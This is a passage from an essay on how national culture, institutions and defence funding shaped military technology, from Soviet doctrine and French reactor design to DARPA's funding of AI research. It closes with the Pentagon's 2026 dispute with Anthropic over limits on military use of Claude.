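External threat is the most obvious rival explanation. Berger accepts that it shaped the alliances of West Germany, which had Soviet forces on its border and wanted its allies close, and Japan, an island that worried about being dragged into other countries' wars. Budgets matter too, since a poor country cannot buy what a rich one can. Evangelista, in *Innovation and the Arms Race*, emphasises state institutions. American weapons tended to begin with researchers and officers promoting their own ideas, while the centralised Soviet system produced new weapons on orders from the top, usually in response to foreign developments. According to *How technology fuels the arms race*, Soviet secrecy discouraged invention, but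 central control made it easier to concentrate resources on mass production. The last rival explanation is the mission, meaning the job the technology had to do.

In Adamsky's Soviet case, culture is hard to separate from the second of these, money. Leese (2023) recounts that Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, the chief of the Soviet general staff and a leading advocate of the new theory, told an American that his country would never catch up in modern arms without an economic revolution. An army short of computers can still write about how computers will change war. Farley (2010), in *Sunday Book Review*, adds that the three countries are not independent cases. The Soviet theorists were studying American weapons, the Israelis read the Soviet theorists and used American technology, and the Americans eventually translated the Soviet journals. Some of the first Americans to take the theory seriously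 worked in the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, and they had grown up in the same national culture as the colleagues who ignored it.

### Five countries and their reactors

Nuclear power allows a better comparison because several countries chose reactor designs within about fifteen years of each other. A reactor that runs on natural uranium turns some of it into plutonium, which can be used in bombs. If military aims determined the choice, countries that wanted bombs should have built reactors suited to making plutonium, and the others should have chosen different designs.

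| Country | Wanted plutonium for its own bombs | Had enriched uranium to spare for power stations | Main early power reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Yes | Yes | Light water |
| Soviet Union | Yes | Yes | Graphite with water cooling; pressurised water |
| Britain | Yes | Very little | Graphite with gas cooling |
| France | Yes, at first unofficially | No | Graphite with gas cooling |
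| Canada | No | No | Heavy water |

Canada doesn't fit the pattern, because it had decided against building a bomb, yet its heavy-water reactors were good at making plutonium. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a heavy-water research reactor that Canada had supplied. Canada's expertise did come from a wartime Allied project that was partly about plutonium. But whether a country had a supply of enriched uranium, which light-water reactors need, explains its choice of reactor better than its military aims do.

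Culture explains the table even less well. Britain and France had very different political traditions, but both chose graphite reactors cooled by carbon dioxide, and according to Atomic Insights' *CO2* they did so independently. Helium would have been a better coolant, but the United States had most of the supply and still controlled it in case it needed airships in a war. The Soviet Union developed two kinds of reactor under one government. Its graphite power reactors descended from the ones that made plutonium for its bombs, and its pressurised-water reactors developed alongside those for its submarines.

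Military aims had more influence on details within each type of reactor, as *Political Designs* (Hecht, 2019) shows for France. In 1951 the committee that ran the French atomic energy commission, the CEA, chose natural-uranium reactors and set a target of 15 kilograms of plutonium in five years, although no French government had decided to build a bomb. The committee said it preferred graphite to heavy water because France already made graphite. An engineer who worked on the early designs told Hecht that many of the scientists with heavy-water experience were Communists, and that choosing graphite was also a convenient way to leave them out.

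Hecht compares two reactors that French engineers designed in the 1950s. G2 belonged to the atomic energy commission (CEA), which wanted plutonium, and EDF1 belonged to the national electricity company (EDF), which wanted cheap power. Both reactors used natural uranium, graphite and carbon dioxide, and both organisations worked on each.

Bomb makers want plutonium-239. If fuel stays in a reactor too long, some of the plutonium-239 turns into heavier forms that can set off a bomb unpredictably, so the CEA wanted every piece of fuel out within 250 days. The G2 reactor had 1,200 channels with up to 28 pieces in each, or up to 33,600 in all. Replacing them every 250 days meant changing about 134 a day, and stopping the reactor each time would have kept it shut down for too much of the year. The CEA therefore paid for a machine that could change the fuel while the reactor ran. The machine moved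 along the face of the reactor on a crane, and its radiation shielding weighed 56 tons.

EDF wanted to leave fuel in the reactor for as long as possible to get the most heat from it. Its engineers planned to stop the reactor to refuel it, which was cheaper and limited how much bomb-grade plutonium the CEA could ask them for. They turned the channels upright so that the gas would rise naturally as it warmed, which saved pumping power and made the reactor safer if the blowers failed. They also put the reactor inside a containment sphere, whereas G2 had only a large building to keep out the weather.

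This comparison is close to a controlled experiment because the country, decade, fuel and basic design were the same. French culture therefore cannot explain why the CEA's reactor could refuel while running and EDF's could not. The reactors' different missions don't explain every difference either. EDF's engineers often assumed that their design had to differ from the CEA's, and by the mid-1960s they were finding ways to refuel their own reactors without stopping them. The two organisations also had different politics. The CEA's leaders were Gaullists who gave the work to hand-picked private companies, while EDF's engineers distrusted private industry and insisted on coordinating the project themselves. Each organisation's outlook clearly affected its design, but the two rival outlooks existed within the same country.

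National pride mattered in France. Hecht, in *Le Rayonnement de la France*, asks how France, more than any other country, came to equate technical prowess with national glory. That pride helps explain why France wanted nuclear power so much, but it did not tie the country to one reactor design. In 1969 France gave up its own gas-cooled design for an American light-water one, which its engineers adapted and came to treat as French.

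### Was Britain an unmilitary country?

The historian David Edgerton argues in *Warfare State* (2005) that many historians were badly wrong about twentieth-century Britain. They once described it as a country run by gentlemen with classics degrees, who understood neither science nor weapons and neglected both. C. P. Snow's lecture on the "two cultures" of literature and science encouraged this picture.

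*The British military-industrial complex in history* (Edgerton, 2008) estimates that Britain's arms industry employed at least 84,000 people between the world wars, when the country had supposedly disarmed. Britain launched seven aircraft carriers before the Second World War, while Germany and Italy completed none. According to *Warfare State*, a review of Edgerton's book in the journal Logos, British welfare spending did not regain its 1932 peak relative to military spending until 1970.

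The reputation survived partly because of which arms exports people chose to count. In the 1930s the secretary of the British cabinet, Maurice Hankey, tried to refute a Communist claim that Britain was the world's largest arms exporter. He put Britain's share of the trade in 1934 at only 11.1 per cent, behind France and Czechoslovakia. His figure left out sales to the empire, and the statistics did not cover warships or military aircraft, two of Britain's main products. Even by this measure, Britain had been the largest exporter from 1929 to 1931, with up to 28.1 per cent of the trade.

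Edgerton thinks historians still mistakenly treat aviation and nuclear power as civilian technologies that armies borrowed. He calls them military technologies that civilians later used, and doubts that they would have existed without rival states. That goes further than Ruttan, who thought commercial aircraft would have arrived anyway, but later.

Edgerton has his own theory of national style. *Liberal Militarism and the British State* (Edgerton, 1991) describes a British way of war that relied on technology and experts, and that targeted the enemy's industry and civilians as well as its armed forces. This kind of militarism was easy to overlook because Britain had no conscription for most of the century and its generals stayed out of politics. It may have come from liberal beliefs, but a rich island that depended on trade also had practical reasons to prefer ships and bombers to a mass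 army. Edgerton's evidence cannot separate these two explanations, but it does show that a nation's image of itself is a poor guide to what its factories make.

The same caution applies to West Germany. The country Berger describes as antimilitarist had nearly half a million soldiers in the 1980s and exported tanks and submarines. Its restraint was mostly about sending troops abroad and fighting wars of its own, and much less about owning advanced weapons.

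### Why the Soviet Union had no civilian network

The Soviet Union had no equivalent of the civilian networks that grew out of ARPANET. Peters (2016), in *The Soviet Internet*, rejects the obvious cultural explanation that a secretive state did not want its citizens exchanging information. He also rejects the idea that Soviet engineers were too backward to build one, because the Soviet armed forces had working computer networks.

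Soviet scientists did try to put computers to civilian use. In 1959 Anatoly Kitov, an army engineer, wrote to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, suggesting that computers could help to run the economy. In a second letter he proposed that military computer centres should do civilian work too, which offended the people who controlled the computers. According to Mamali (2017), neither letter reached Khrushchev, and Kitov lost his party membership and his military post because of the second.

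Viktor Glushkov, a mathematician in Kiev, had a much bigger plan, a network linking Moscow to tens of thousands of computer centres in factories so that planners could manage the whole economy in real time. CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet* describes how he presented it on 1 October 1970 to the Politburo, the small group that ruled the country. The finance minister, who did not want a rival agency to control the network, described a poultry farm where a computer played music to hens when they laid eggs, and suggested that simple uses like that were enough for now. Glushkov kept campaigning for his plan until he died in 1982.

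Peters blames this failure on ministries and officials who competed without rules, whereas American researchers had steady public money and shared their work. In an extract from his book *How Not to Network a Nation*, published by e-flux, he writes, "The capitalists behaved like socialists while the socialists behaved like capitalists." His account fits Evangelista's well. The Soviet armed forces paid for networks, but civilians benefited little because the institutions that owned them would not share.

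Peters may dismiss backwardness too quickly. *Tales of the Mirror World, Part 2* (2017) cites a January 1970 count of 5,500 computers in the Soviet Union and 62,500 in the United States. A few military networks show that Soviet engineers knew how to connect computers, but Glushkov needed machines for factories across the country. His system also would not have been much like the internet, because he designed it to help a central authority give better orders.

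If culture includes the behaviour of every ministry, a cultural explanation only restates the institutional one. This is the problem with arguing that hoarding information was itself part of Soviet culture.

### Google's two decisions

In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone video. Google did not renew its contract and promised not to develop AI for weapons or certain kinds of surveillance, according to the privacy group EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). Google removed that promise in February 2025, as Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon named Google among eight companies that had agreed to supply AI for its classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI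 Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

American beliefs about war did not reverse in seven years, so national culture cannot explain both decisions. It also cannot explain why Google accepted military terms in the same year that Anthropic, another American company, was disputing its own terms with the Pentagon.

The change was less sudden than the two dates suggest. Even in 2018, Google said it would keep working with armed forces in areas such as cybersecurity and training. In 2021, Google and Amazon won a $1.2 billion contract, Project Nimbus, to provide cloud computing to the Israeli government. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that the contract barred the companies from denying service to particular government bodies. Google says the work is not directed at highly sensitive or classified military uses. But if Google cannot refuse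 service to a particular government body, it has limited power to keep a promise about what that body does with the service.

Some Google employees resisted, as Berger's theory would suggest. The company dismissed dozens of employees after protests against Nimbus in 2024. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, resigned over its military contracts. Her colleague Alex Turner also left, after trying to stop the Pentagon deal from inside, as he describes in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. Many of the staff seem to have kept the values they had in 2018, but managers paid less attention to them than before.

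Two of Google's senior AI executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, explained the 2025 decision by pointing to "global competition" in an "increasingly complex geopolitical landscape", according to Jersey Evening Post's *Google drops pledge on not using AI for weapons* (2025). They were citing an external threat, though a company that mainly wanted the business would say the same. Between 2018 and 2025, Russia had invaded Ukraine, competition with China had sharpened, rival AI companies had begun selling to the Pentagon, and a new administration had taken office. All of these changes favoured the decision, so it is impossible to tell from Google's case alone which mattered most.

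### Rearmament and military AI elsewhere

Germany's response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine has since tested Berger's theory. On 27 February 2022, three days after the invasion began, Chancellor Olaf Scholz announced a special military fund of €100 billion. That June the lower house of parliament voted by 567 to 96 to change the constitution to allow it. No one had attacked a German city, and the American alliance was intact, so the shock was milder than the ones Berger had in mind. The change also met far less opposition than his theory predicts for such a sharp break.

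In December 2022 Japan decided to raise its defence spending to 2 per cent of national income by 2027, roughly double the old level, but it did not change the pacifist article of its constitution. The deaths of people who remembered the Second World War probably made rearmament easier in both Germany and Japan, but generational change is too gradual to explain why Germany changed its policy within three days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. External threat explains the timing much better. Culture may explain the long delay before that, since Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 had changed German policy only a little.

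Germany and Japan now both want AI for their armed forces. Helsing, which makes AI-guided strike drones, started in Munich in 2021, a year before Scholz's speech. Japan's defence ministry published its first AI policy in 2024, citing a shortage of recruits from a shrinking population as one reason. The European Union has some of the world's strictest rules for civilian AI, but its AI Act exempts systems used only for military purposes.

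China has a very different political system from the United States, but its army also buys AI from private companies. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk and two colleagues at Georgetown University, examined the Chinese army's purchasing records and found that most of its AI equipment suppliers were private technology firms founded after 2010. Both armies bought from the companies that had the skills. The Chinese government has much more power over its companies than the US government does, which is again a difference in institutions rather than culture.

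### How forces use what they have

Adamsky's pattern seems more useful for explaining how armies use AI once they have it. Israel again used a new technology on a large scale before anyone had agreed on rules for it. In 2024 Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that after the Hamas attack of October 2023, a system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. They said officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a target before approving a strike. The army denied that a machine chose its targets. An army that values improvisation may be more willing to use a system this way. But the same officers said the rules had been much stricter in earlier wars, so the shock of the attack and the orders that followed must explain a good deal of how the army used Lavender.

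Japan offers clearer evidence that culture matters. In 2017 the defence ministry raised its research fund for universities and companies from 600 million yen a year to 11 billion. The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, responded by reaffirming its 1950 and 1967 statements against military research, and many universities would not let their staff apply. Neither the larger budget nor the threat from North Korea, which was testing missiles that year, can explain the refusal. It came from beliefs that Japanese scientists had adopted after the war and written into the rules of their institutions, much as Berger describes. In the last few years, as Japan has rearmed, many more universities have applied.

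## How did defence funding shape AI research before today's models?

While Japan's scientists were renouncing military research, American computer scientists were building the new field of artificial intelligence, largely with the Pentagon's money. ARPA opened a computing office under Joseph Licklider in 1962. The office paid for ARPANET and much of the early work on AI, and at first it asked for very little in return.

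Licklider believed in funding people rather than projects. In 1963 he gave MIT $2.2 million, much of it for Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders. Grants of two or three million dollars a year to MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon became routine, according to Koch and Peterson (2024). Their history, *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, draws on archives, 45 interviews and data on 90,000 research papers. Allen Newell of Carnegie Mellon recalled that researchers told ARPA only in general terms what they planned to do, and then did what they thought right.

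Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford said that what he and his colleagues knew about the military "could be put in a thimble". They explained the military value of their work so poorly that agency staff wrote new justifications and attached them to the proposals. The researchers never saw these, although students later obtained some through freedom of information requests. The military purpose of early AI research was mostly in the paperwork, whereas the Navy's interests had determined which parts of the ocean scientists studied.

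ARPA had more influence over who did the research. Most of its money went to a few universities, and it often recruited its managers from the same circle. The leading researchers at those universities favoured symbolic AI, in which a program follows rules that people have written. The rival approach was the neural network, a web of simple units that learns by adjusting the connections between them. Neural networks lost support after Minsky and a colleague published a damaging critique in 1969. ARPA's heavy funding of symbolic AI may have made this worse, but computers were also far too slow for large networks.

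If ARPA had not funded AI research, companies would probably not have made up the missing money. IBM and AT&T started small AI programmes in the 1950s, but the National Research Council found that both companies cut their programmes back when marketable results seemed more than a decade away.

### Congress asks what the money is for

In 1969, at the height of opposition to the Vietnam War, Congress passed an amendment by Senator Mike Mansfield that barred the Pentagon from paying for research without a direct military purpose. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) reports that Congress repealed the amendment the next year but the Pentagon kept the policies it had adopted to comply. ARPA added "Defense" to its name in 1972. Larry Roberts, who ran the agency's computing office, recalled taking on more development work because it was easier to defend than research, and telling Congress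 about AI's possible uses rather than its theory.

George Heilmeier, who became DARPA's director in 1975, went much further and expected every proposal to explain what was new about the idea, how to measure success and what "mid-term exams" would test its progress. He thought one group of AI researchers wanted "a cashier's booth set up in the Pentagon", because they told him that his job was to get the money to good people without asking questions.

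In the early 1970s about 60 per cent of the computing office's money went to basic research and 40 per cent to applied work. Under Heilmeier the proportions roughly reversed, while the total stayed flat. He sharply cut funding for speech recognition when it missed its targets, and supported a simulated naval command centre. Besides the pressure to show military relevance, AI research faced a decline in DARPA's overall budget, which shrank between 1970 and 1976 after inflation.

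### A billion dollars for thinking machines

Robert Kahn, one of the designers of TCP/IP, took over the computing office in 1979. He thought chips, computers with many processors and AI were all ready for large advances, and could together produce intelligent machines. In October 1981 Japan alarmed Congress by announcing a ten-year programme with much the same goal. The Reagan administration was also raising defence spending.

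Kahn wanted to improve the underlying technology and see what it made possible. His director, Robert Cooper, had to persuade Congress and the armed forces to fund the work, so he insisted on products they could picture. The 1983 plan, Strategic Computing, therefore included a demonstration project for each of three services.

| Project | Service | Aim | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous Land Vehicle | Army | A driverless scout that could cross 50 km of country at up to 60 km/h and report what it found | Cancelled, though research continued on a Carnegie Mellon vehicle, NavLab |
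| Pilot's Associate | Air Force | Software to monitor the aircraft, plan tactics and understand the pilot's speech | Cancelled after producing some useful parts |
| Battle management | Navy | Software to assess threats, track the fleet's readiness and suggest plans | Two working systems for planning and analysis |

All three relied on expert systems, programs that apply if-then rules collected from human specialists. The planners estimated that the land vehicle would need 6,500 rules and have to apply 7,000 a second. Existing systems had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 a second. To interpret its camera images, the vehicle needed a computer that weighed no more than 500 pounds and ran hundreds or thousands of times faster than those available.

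Clinton Kelly, who ran the project, had asked vision researchers what they could achieve and then added about 20 per cent to their figures. He compromised after protests. He expected ambitious targets to speed up the research. But in August 1984 DARPA hired the company building the vehicle, and some of the vision researchers did not get contracts until a year or more later. For its first demonstration, planned for May 1985, the vehicle had to follow one kilometre of mostly straight, paved road. The company used mainly off-the-shelf parts because it had no time to wait for the research.

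Strategic Computing cost just over $1 billion, according to DARPA's accounts. Roland and Shiman conclude that it never achieved machine intelligence, mainly because its parts were not successfully integrated. Computer vision and general-purpose expert systems disappointed, but speech recognition and language processing met or exceeded their goals. By some accounts, a program for planning military transport was useful enough in the 1991 Gulf War to repay everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI. By then DARPA had turned to supercomputers for scientific calculation.

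DARPA commissioned this history, argued with the historians over who would control the findings, and withdrew its funding before they had finished. The historians saw more of the agency's files than an outsider could, but not all of them. John Alic, who reviewed the book in *Computer technology* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2003), thought it misleading to call the programme a failure when its goals had kept changing, but he saw few civilian spin-offs. About 90 per cent of the machines sold by Thinking Machines, the programme's best-known computer maker, had gone to federal agencies or defence contractors. Kahn was right that AI would need computers that do many calculations at once, but the chips that later made this possible came from the video game market.

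### How a speech contest worked

A new way of judging results contributed a good deal to progress in speech recognition. In 1969 John Pierce, a senior manager at Bell Laboratories, compared the field's attractions to those of schemes for turning water into petrol. DARPA was still wary in 1985, when one of its managers, Allen Sears, proposed a contest. Every team would work on the same task and then transcribe a recording it had not heard before. The team with the most correct words would get the grant, and all the teams would have to explain their methods. The approach became known as the common task method, or benchmarking.

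Charles Wayne, who had come to DARPA from the National Security Agency, ran the first contest in 1987. Carnegie Mellon entered a system built on rules about speech. The engineering company BBN entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering". The model treats speech as a chain of sounds that the computer cannot observe directly. It learns from transcribed recordings how each sound tends to appear in the signal and which sounds usually follow it. It then looks for the words most likely to have produced a new recording.

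Suppose a speaker says "leave port" over a noisy line. The blurred second word sounds slightly more like "fort", so the system gives "fort" a 0.4 chance of producing that sound and "port" a 0.3 chance. But in the training transcripts, "port" follows "leave" 5 per cent of the time and "fort" only 0.5 per cent. Multiplying the two figures for each word gives 0.015 for "port" and 0.002 for "fort", so the system writes "port" without needing a rule about ships.

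BBN's system won narrowly. DARPA invited five more teams the next year, and the statistical model beat the rules decisively. In two years, the contest settled a dispute that researchers had not resolved by arguing. Its measure was crude, though, because a system lost no more marks for missing the "not" in "do not fire" than for missing a "the".

*The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, traces benchmarks to the late 1950s and notes that they faded in the 1970s. DARPA did not invent them, but *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) argues that it had the authority and money to make them normal. This helped move AI from written rules towards machine learning, in which programs learn from data. The practice soon spread to image recognition and text search. Companies such as Netflix later paid for contests, and leading conferences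 came to expect record scores from the papers they accepted.

Benchmarking does well on two of the tests of military influence, since DARPA specified it and civilians kept using it. But DARPA specified how to judge a system and left the design to the contestants.

### From many methods to one

Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking also narrowed the field. Researchers once judged a method partly by how simple it was, how well people could understand its decisions and how much data it needed, but leaderboards usually rank methods only by accuracy.

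The narrowing became obvious after a 2012 contest based on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million labelled pictures. AlexNet, a neural network from the University of Toronto, made far fewer errors than any other entry. Its design closely resembled a network from 1989, but it had 60 million adjustable numbers instead of about 10,000, and its makers trained it on graphics chips. From 2013 the number of papers on neural networks rose sharply, while research on other methods stayed level, so its share of the field shrank. If researchers need a record score to publish, their safest plan is to enlarge the model that holds the current record.

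*The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation* adds that the two trends reinforced each other. Nobody could easily explain how a large network reached its answers, so its score became the main way to judge it. But scores can mislead. *Position* (2026) cites studies in which the winner depended on the choice of test set, or in which random variation between training runs was larger than the reported improvement.

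Benchmarking cannot have narrowed the field by itself, because about 25 years passed between DARPA's first speech contest and AlexNet. In that time, several kinds of machine learning competed on benchmarks, and each became popular for a while. Then the supply of fast chips and internet data grew, and neural networks could use both much better than rival methods could. The contests made this advantage obvious, so they probably affected how quickly the field converged more than which method it converged on.

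Geoffrey Hinton, who led the Toronto group, had moved from the United States to Canada in 1987, partly because he did not want to depend on Pentagon money. His group still showed that its approach worked in the kind of contest that DARPA had made standard.

### Desert races and a talking assistant

In 2000 Congress set a goal of making a third of the army's ground combat vehicles unmanned by 2015. DARPA responded with races for driverless vehicles. In 2004 it offered $1 million for completing a 142-mile course in the Mojave Desert, and the best entrant got just over seven miles. The next year five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford won $2 million. The 2007 race, on a disused air base, required vehicles to cover 60 kilometres of streets in under six hours, according to StrategyPage's *Logistics* (2022). Carnegie Mellon, the home of NavLab, won.

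DARPA set the course and let the entrants decide how to build the vehicle, much as it had with speech recognition. Google then hired leading members of the Stanford and Carnegie Mellon teams for its self-driving project, which became the taxi company Waymo. The army fell far short of the 2015 goal. Its vehicles would have to cross rough country under fire, whereas a taxi company can choose a city with good roads and map every street.

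DARPA also paid for an office assistant. In 2003 it asked SRI International, a research institute in California, to lead CALO, a project to help commanders and their staff manage email, meetings and schedules. SRI set up a company in 2007 to turn some of the work into a consumer product, Siri. Apple bought the company in 2010 and put Siri on the iPhone the next year. Siri's developers began instead with tasks such as finding a restaurant or booking a taxi. DARPA's money helped Siri arrive sooner, but consumers had much more influence on what it did.

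### What the Pentagon asks researchers for

In *Basic Research, Lethal Effects*, Widder, Gururaja and Suchman (2024) examined how the Pentagon describes the research it wants. They downloaded 46,175 calls for proposals from the government's grants website and kept 7,187 Pentagon documents from 2007 to 2023. They used software to search the texts, sort them by topic and match yearly versions of the same call. They then read some of the documents closely, including those from three long-running programmes of "basic" research and a group of DARPA calls that mentioned AI.

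Basic research is supposed to seek knowledge without a particular product in mind, and many academics find it easier to accept military money on those terms. Widder and colleagues argue that the label "basic research" hides a military purpose. A 2024 call for faculty fellowships invited ambitious "blue sky" research but required it to relate to long-term national security. Its examples included brain research that could help connect soldiers to AI systems. In 2016, the same programme's neuroscience topic had included helping people recover from brain injuries. Another call for basic research suggested that laser sensing could help artillery find targets.

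The Pentagon also often followed academics' lead, adding new techniques to its funding calls shortly after they became popular in the field. Officials would praise a technique and then point out a problem that kept it from working in battle, which justified another round of funding. Widder and colleagues call this the "one small problem" caveat.

The calls show what the Pentagon asked for, but not which projects it funded or what the researchers did. Close reading of selected documents also cannot show how common each pattern was. Feigenbaum's story is a reason for caution, because the military language in 1970s files revealed little about the research. But his colleagues never saw that language, while today's applicants read it before they write their proposals. The language probably has more effect now, especially at a university like Carnegie Mellon, which gets 42 per cent of its research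 funding from the Pentagon.

### The transformer came from Google

Large language models, the basis of today's chatbots, have commercial origins. In 2013 Google researchers showed that a network could learn how words are related by predicting words in ordinary, unlabelled text. In 2017 another Google team introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models since. Earlier networks processed a passage one word at a time, whereas a transformer compares every word with every other, so it can connect a pronoun with a name several sentences earlier. This takes a lot of computing, because doubling the length of a passage quadruples the number of comparisons. OpenAI, a private laboratory, then trained transformers on large amounts of text to make its GPT models.

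No defence agency commissioned the transformer, and by then companies could easily outspend the government. Koch and Peterson estimate that the federal government spent more than $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion.

Even so, Google's team demonstrated the transformer on a public English-to-German translation benchmark, where it scored 28.4 BLEU, more than two points above the previous best. BLEU counts the words and short phrases that a machine's translation shares with human ones. IBM researchers had developed it partly with DARPA money.

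The Pentagon was slow to see the value of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. Around the time the transformer appeared, it was still warning of deep learning's "crippling fragility" in its calls for research proposals, and in several of them it told applicants not to use the technique.

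## How much power does a defence buyer have over AI developers today?

When the Pentagon began buying large language models, the companies selling them hardly needed its money, so its purchases give it far less leverage than it had over chip makers in the early 1960s. Its legal powers are much stronger, and in 2026 it used them against Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, for refusing to let it use Claude for every lawful purpose. Other companies accepted the terms Anthropic had rejected.

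### What the Pentagon's money is worth

The Congressional Research Service estimates that American defence research made up 36 per cent of the world's research and development spending in 1960 and less than 4 per cent in 2016. Most of the fall came from companies and other countries spending more. A patron that pays for a third of the world's research can decide what many engineers work on, but with a much smaller share it mostly has to choose from what others have made.

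In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million (CDAO, 2025). Anthropic's ran for two years, according to a ruling in its later lawsuit, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), so it could bring in at most $100 million a year on average. In February 2026 Anthropic said its sales were running at $14 billion a year. At that rate, the contract could supply about 0.7 per cent of its revenue (100 ÷ 14,000).

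Google had even less reason to care about the money. Its parent company, Alphabet, said in February 2026 that it planned to spend $175 billion to $185 billion that year on data centres and other equipment. $200 million would cover about ten hours of that spending.

The Pentagon had lost most of its influence over chipmakers by the time the government was buying only a tenth of their chips. If influence depended only on market share, the Pentagon would have almost no influence over AI developers.

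The contract ceilings don't include what developers earn from other agencies or from defence contractors that build Claude or ChatGPT into their own products. They also don't include the cost of falling out with the Pentagon. Axios' *AI policy's new power center* quotes one of Anthropic's lawyers as saying that at least 100 customers had asked to pause or cancel their contracts within weeks of the company's break with the Pentagon. Anthropic told a court that it might lose hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic was asking for an emergency order, so it had reason to give a high figure, but a loss of $1 billion would be five times the maximum value of its Pentagon contract.

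### Powers that do not depend on sales

A defence buyer can write conditions into a contract of any size. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services. The clause lets the government use a model for anything the law permits, even if the developer's usage policy forbids it. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, drafted similar language, so the military's demand may spread to the rest of the government.

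The Pentagon also decides who may do classified work. It vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top secret clearance, and it has to approve the computer systems that run a model as well as the company that makes it. These checks keep unsuitable suppliers out, but they also make an approved supplier harder to replace, because a rival may have to wait for the same approvals.

The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, lets the president make companies put government orders first. Hegseth threatened to use it to obtain Claude without restrictions. He never did, so no court has decided whether the law can force a developer to supply a model on terms it rejects, let alone retrain one.

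A supply chain risk designation is a legal finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it can bar the supplier from defence work. Congress created this power mainly to keep spies and saboteurs out of government computers.

*U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes two further directives that President Trump issued in June 2026. An executive order of 2 June lets the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily submit those models for government review before release.

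A memorandum of 6 June puts more pressure on suppliers by allowing the government to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policy. Suppliers must also get permission before they disable, degrade or modify a model that soldiers depend on, according to *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026). Read literally, that rule would require a developer to ask before fixing a safety fault. The memorandum also orders thorough testing and forbids unauthorised or unlawful surveillance of Americans, which leaves room for surveillance that is lawful and authorised.

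The government also has some power over AI developers that doesn't come from buying their products. Constantin reports that in June it ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and developers in India lost access to them overnight.

### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had a version called Claude Gov, with looser rules than the commercial one. Users could use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which a system selects and attacks a target without a person making the decision.

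These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical way to enforce the limits.

In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its platform for AI tools, and told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, spent three months exchanging emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be fatal, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

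The Pentagon objected above all to giving an unelected supplier a veto, since voters choose the president and Congress passes the laws that soldiers must obey. It also worried that a commander who had built Claude into a plan could not stop in the middle of an operation to discuss a usage policy. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it needed an exception. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) likewise argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that the military faces too much uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

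Anthropic answered that it had never objected to any particular operation, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. A customer can normally avoid a supplier's veto by switching to another. The Pentagon could not switch quickly because it had come to rely on Claude for classified work, which made its complaint more reasonable.

The Pentagon's promise to obey the law did not settle the dispute, because the law allows much of what Anthropic wanted to rule out. Senator Warren, a Democrat, pointed out in a letter to Hegseth that no law forbids the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons in war (Warren 2026). Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Pentagon can rewrite that policy without asking Congress. It also buys large commercial data sets that contain personal information about Americans.

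On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. He threatened to designate the company a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act if it did not. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, allowing six months for the Pentagon and others to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

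The negotiations continued after the ultimatum expired. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received formal notice of the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close here".

### Eight willing suppliers

OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements to use technology from eight companies on its classified networks. The companies were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, the chip maker Nvidia, the start-up Reflection, and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. The Pentagon says the agreements allow "lawful operational use".

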